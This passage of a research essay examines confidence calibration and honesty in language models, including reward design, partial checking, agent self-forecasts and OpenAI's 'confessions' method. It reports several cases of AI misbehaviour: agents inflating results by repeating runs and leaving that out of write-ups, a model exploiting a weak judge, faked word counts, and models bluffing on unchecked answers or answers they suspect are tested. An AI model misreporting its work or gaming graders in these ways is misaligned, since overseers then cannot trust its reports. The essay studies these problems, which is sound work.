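The results also show that honesty and calibration can diverge. Llama's stated confidence matched its agreement best after training with self-prediction. However, its agreement predicted correctness better after ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Brier score of 0.20 compared with 0.26.

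How faithful a model appears also depends on how its internal confidence is measured. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same written reasoning against three internal measures. Scores based on agreement among samples were usually lower and more variable than those based on the other two. A model trained to express confidence that matches agreement among its samples may therefore look less honest by another measure.

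### A number at the end or a marker along the way

Guo and colleagues compared two ways for a model to express doubt. In one, they trained the model to state its confidence after its answer, using the same reward as Damani and colleagues. Its calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

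The other version writes a marker meaning "uncertain" whenever its reasoning reaches a doubtful point. The rewards were as follows.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is p, a marked answer earns 3.5p on average and an unmarked one earns 7p − 2, so marking earns more when p is below 57%. The marker can separate right answers from wrong ones because it lowers the reward for right answers and raises it for wrong ones.

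After training, the marker appeared in 59% of wrong answers across six datasets, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but part of the gain came from formatting, because the model often failed to write a final answer line before training. The researchers also used the marker to decide when to look up evidence, and a probe made the final decision at each marker. This combination caught 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% before training.

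The probe on the untrained model had already caught 86% of wrong answers, with about as many false alarms, so much of the information was present before training. Training the model to use the marker mainly made that information visible in the text, early enough for a program to look up evidence before the model committed to an answer.

Guo and colleagues compared the model's activations layer by layer before and after each kind of training. They measured how similarly the two versions arranged the same examples, where 1 means identically. For the version that states its confidence as a number, similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer, and the model's predictions changed almost only at the confidence digit. The original model already had some internal structure related to confidence, but it gave high numbers to right and wrong answers alike. Training improved how the model converted that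 structure into a number.

The marker changed more. Similarity fell steadily in the later layers, and predictions changed for both the marker and the words around it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had to build a new internal state to signal doubt in the middle of its reasoning. Some of the difference may come from learning a new word, since the marker and its use were unfamiliar, while any model has seen countless percentages.

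The case for a causal tie is stronger for the number than for the words, because the number draws on information the model had before it was rewarded for reporting confidence. But both versions learned from an answer key. The reward kept the words accurate, and nothing in the model's structure would prevent a different reward from separating them from that information again.

### When a model is consistently wrong

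A model that has learned the wrong station for *To Serve and Protect* may name that station every time it is asked. If training has taught the model to report how often its answers agree, it will honestly report 100%, and the reader will completely trust a wrong answer.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Althoubi describes an experiment by Hexiang Tan and colleagues (2025), who sampled 15 answers per question and separated errors the model made every time from errors it made only sometimes. A measure based on how much the answers varied detected the occasional errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for the constant errors was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The constant errors did not become rarer in larger models.

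Althoubi also cites Kaihua Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. When the order of the options changed, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%.

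Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when Qwen3 models had reasoning on than when they had it off.

| Benchmark and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH-500), 8B | 38% | 51% |
| Competition math (MATH-500), 32B | 30% | 49% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), 8B | 65% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), 32B | 61% | 74% |

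The chance rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, because a reasoning model gets few problems wrong more than once. Nine of the combinations had enough problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning to allow a separate comparison. On those problems alone, the chance still rose in all nine.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, from 37% to 14% when averaged over the ten combinations. But agreement is less useful for spotting the errors that remain. On the math problems, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the smaller model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger one.

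Sampling more answers can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If the model's activations also contain no sign of doubt, only outside evidence can reveal the error, such as a broadcaster's archive that lists the correct station.

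## Does honesty survive when answers are rarely checked?

Hardly anyone checks every answer a chatbot gives, even when a source such as a television archive could confirm it. Training also leaves many answers unchecked. A developer may have an answer key for math problems and trivia, but only a judge's opinion of letters, legal explanations and research summaries. Marsili points out that a false claim can damage a human speaker's reputation only if someone detects it. Similarly, a calibration reward acts only on the answers that a grader scores, while a judge who favors confident answers may be rewarding bluffs on all the others.

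### A calculation with partial checking

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose a grader with an answer key checks a share v of a model's answers and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, s. The other answers go to a judge who can't tell right from wrong and adds a × s to the reward. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the part of the average reward that depends on s is

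(1 − v) × a × s − v × (s − p)²

Raising s slightly gains (1 − v) × a from the judge and loses 2v × (s − p) to the grader, per unit of confidence. The two balance at

s = p + a × (1 − v) / (2v)

with a ceiling of 100%. The table uses a = 0.2, so the judge gives 0.2 points more to an answer stated with certainty than to one stated with 0% confidence.

| Share checked, v | Exaggeration | Report for a 30% chance | Report for a 60% chance | Report for a 90% chance |
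|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 10 points | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 25% | 30 points | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 12.5% | 70 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Below the 100% ceiling, the exaggeration is the same for every answer, so a reader who knew its size could subtract it. If the grader checks a quarter of the answers, "60%" means 30% and "90%" means 60%. But "100%" could mean anything from 70% upwards, so no correction can recover the model's actual confidence.

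As checks become rarer, this pooling covers more answers. In the earlier example, a model is right on 90% of one group of questions and 30% of another. Once the grader checks only one answer in eight, the model does best by stating 100% for both groups, so its confidence no longer separates them. When v is a / (2 + a) or less, about 9% here, the model does best by stating 100% even for answers that have no chance of being right.

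Kartik's model of lying costs also produced exaggeration and pooling at the top. Because confidence can't go above 100%, it can become uninformative as checks become rarer, well before checking stops.

A developer who can't check more answers could give each check more weight. With a tenth of answers checked, multiplying the grader's reward by nine brings the exaggeration back to 10 points. The multiplication has to include the point for a right answer, because a larger penalty alone can teach the model to give up. Training would also become noisier, since a few answers would supply most of the reward. The developer could instead correct the judge. Cutting *a* from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the exaggeration from 90 points to 9.

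### When the model can tell which answers count

The calculation assumes that the grader makes no mistakes, that the judge's taste never changes, and that training finds the best report. Above all, it assumes that the model can't tell which answers the grader will check. If it can, it earns the most reward by stating p on those answers and 100% on the rest. Current models reportedly often suspect they are being tested, which makes that assumption less safe.

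This can happen even if the model doesn't reason about graders, as long as training can adjust its behaviour separately for different subjects. If the grader checks 90% of math answers and 2% of legal ones, the model scores best by exaggerating its confidence by about 1 point in math and reporting certainty on every legal question. A developer who tested calibration only on math would find almost nothing wrong.

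Shared parameters can help honesty survive, since a habit learned on checked answers can carry over to unchecked ones. Damani and colleagues' reward roughly halved calibration error outside its training domain, which suggests that some of the honesty carried over. But that training didn't reward confidence on other subjects. If a judge did, less of the honesty might survive.

Outsiders don't know v or a for commercial models, so they can test whether confidence is inflated where nobody scores it, but not whether this calculation explains the inflation.

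### Long answers with many claims

A judge may look up only one or two claims in a long answer. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and took their training topics from real conversations with chatbots.

An automated fact-checker compared each sentence with web pages about the topic and gave it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. In one version of the method, reinforcement learning rewarded the stated confidence c, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, according to

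f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

averaged over the sentences. This is the logarithmic rule from *Rewarding Doubt*, extended to partly true sentences, and it is highest when c equals f. A second version used direct preference optimization. Each training pair contained the same text twice, once with the fact-checker's scores and once with random wrong ones.

The table shows how well the Llama versions rated the sentences in a fixed text. Rank correlation measures how consistently more factual sentences get higher confidence: 0 means no relation, and 1 means that ranking the sentences by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by factuality.

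| Version of Llama 3 | Chatbot topics: calibration error | Chatbot topics: rank correlation | Biographies: calibration error | Biographies: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

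On chatbot topics, the untrained model's confidence had almost no relation to which sentences were true. Its error was still only 0.06, probably because its confidence was close to the average factuality of that text. On biographies, it again failed to separate true sentences from false ones, and its error was four times as large. Supervised tuning made the model much better at ranking true sentences above false ones but didn't improve its calibration.

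Zhang and colleagues found no sign that models writing their own text got an easy reward by sticking to safe, trivial sentences. The trained models' answers were about as long and as accurate as before. For the reinforcement learning version of Llama, the rank correlations were between 0.63 and 0.69.

The fact-checker in the reinforcement learning version was a copy of the model being trained, but with access to the web pages. With direct preference optimization, using a copy of the model instead of GPT-4o as the fact-checker made results slightly worse, though still better than the strongest earlier method. A developer can therefore check many more factual claims without a stronger model, as long as suitable documents exist. This doesn't help with questions that no document can answer, such as whether a letter will persuade its reader or whether someone should change jobs.

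### Conversation under pressure

In a conversation, the user is often the judge and may reward agreement more than confidence. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) mentions the company's earlier research, in which models became overly agreeable when the preference signal was too strong. Olmo 3 also became more agreeable during preference training.

Agreeing isn't always dishonest, because an objection can be evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." If users object to half of wrong answers and a tenth of right ones, the chance that the answer is right falls to

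(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 44%

If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, the chance stays at 80%, however firmly they insist.

A judge who rewards giving way pushes reported confidence down in both cases, which makes *a* negative in the calculation above. With *a* = −0.2 and a quarter of answers checked, the model does best by understating its confidence by 30 points, so it would respond to an empty objection by dropping from 80% to 50%. The same model could bluff in its first reply and then understate its confidence as soon as the user objects. If it then endorses the user's wrong answer with certainty, it is bluffing again.

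Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the tuned models they tested favoured their own answers over a user's, but the users didn't argue back. A test of honesty under pressure would need to compare how a model responds to informed and unsupported objections, since a model that always defers or never changes its confidence isn't using what the user knows.

### Agents that predict their own success

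Coding agents read files and edit programs over many steps. Automated tests can show whether the finished program works, but a reward based on those tests doesn't depend on how likely the agent said it was to succeed.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured such forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each task. Another agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success but could not run the tests. It made its estimate before the work began, after reading the finished change, or after reading it with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives average estimates, some calculated from the reported gaps.

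| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the change | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The average estimates were all too high, and the estimates barely separated successes from failures. Those the three models made after reading the finished change had AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The estimates made beforehand were slightly better for every model, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, even though they used less information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

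In one example, an agent had to make a library website return a new book identifier, but its one-line addition failed. The ordinary reviewer had considered the addition sensible and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and had given the addition a 25% chance.

However, looking for bugs didn't always add information. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction made it about equally more pessimistic on both. Rescaling its original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search for bugs, but a forecaster that said 35% every time would do as well as the rescaled estimates on that measure. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further on failed tasks, as they should, but these differences could be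 due to chance.

Agents can also express too much doubt. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success during the work, Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was similar whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so a user who saw it would learn little about whether to step in.

Asking several models did little to guard against wrong predictions. For 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

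The study shows that a model can complete difficult programming tasks without being able to identify which ones it has completed. It doesn't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence, and newer models have replaced the three in the study.

### Professional work

Reports and research projects are harder still to check, because a reader needs to know what the agent did as well as what it wrote. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

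Both agents reported inflated results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. In its record, Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both agents also described their methods as more original than they were, even where their reasoning showed they had drawn on existing work.

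By the earlier definition, presenting those results as real improvements is a bluff, because the agents' own records showed that the repeats would inflate them. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. They also note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The write-ups misled mostly by omission, much as the confident candidates in Tenney's experiments impressed people without making a claim that a score could disprove. A reward that scores stated percentages would not apply to these omissions.

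Agents also misread their own mistakes. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This may have been an honest mistake, since nothing in the account shows that Astra had noticed the cause, but it would mislead a reader of the report either way.

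In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. A person therefore still has to check these models' work, however confident it sounds.

A developer who lacks the resources for such checks during training may use another model as the judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and were sometimes more biased. A stronger judge may therefore catch more errors overall but still be lenient with a model whose writing resembles its own.

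The coding experiment's results were less uniform. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes, so favouritism can't be the main reason for the inflated forecasts.

### Paying separately for a confession

If a judge rewards a good impression, an agent may lose reward for admitting in its report that it repeated runs in the hope of a lucky result. In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to remove this conflict. After the model answers, it is asked for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. The confession never affects the answer's reward.

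Suppose an agent earns 1 point by tricking the grader of its main answer. It would lose the point if it admitted the trick in that answer, but if it admits the trick in a separate confession, it keeps the point and earns more for the admission. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

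In the calculation with partial checking, a perfect confession reward would set a to zero, and the best report would then be p as long as the grader checks any answers at all. Making sure that a is zero is difficult, because a convincing false account might earn as much as a true one when the judge of the confession can't verify what happened. OpenAI's answer, which it calls a key assumption, is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one coherent enough to pass the judge.

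OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate them. In the letter, it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some of the counts were wrong. It then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

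On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so the share of violations the model hid depends on how often it broke instructions. It would have hidden about one violation in 14 if it broke instructions in 60% of cases, and more than one in five if it did so in 20%.

The most informative experiment used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. During training, the weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger judge found the answers less and less accurate, so the model was learning to exploit the weak judge's mistakes. The confessions became more accurate under the same weak judge, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures to comply. Reporting the exploit was apparently the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is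 good evidence that what a judge rewards can matter more than how well it can check.

OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little training data and computation. Confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it, and nobody yet knows whether they would stay honest under much longer training, which would give the model more chances to find false accounts that pass. Most of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model can't confess an error that it has no sign of, such as a false fact it repeats every time.

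The results also concern whether the model followed instructions, not how likely its answers were to be right. Confessions list uncertainties, but OpenAI's announcement includes no calibration error or AUROC for them. The closest evidence on confidence comes from Ma and colleagues, whose method also separated the two rewards and improved calibration. However, their method needed an answer key, and confessions are appealing because they can work without one.

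Separate rewards in training don't prevent selection outside it. A developer will want to release a model that misbehaves less, and might compare versions by how often each one confesses. The version with the fewest confessions may break fewer instructions, or it may admit to fewer of the ones it breaks, and the developer can't tell which from the confessions alone.
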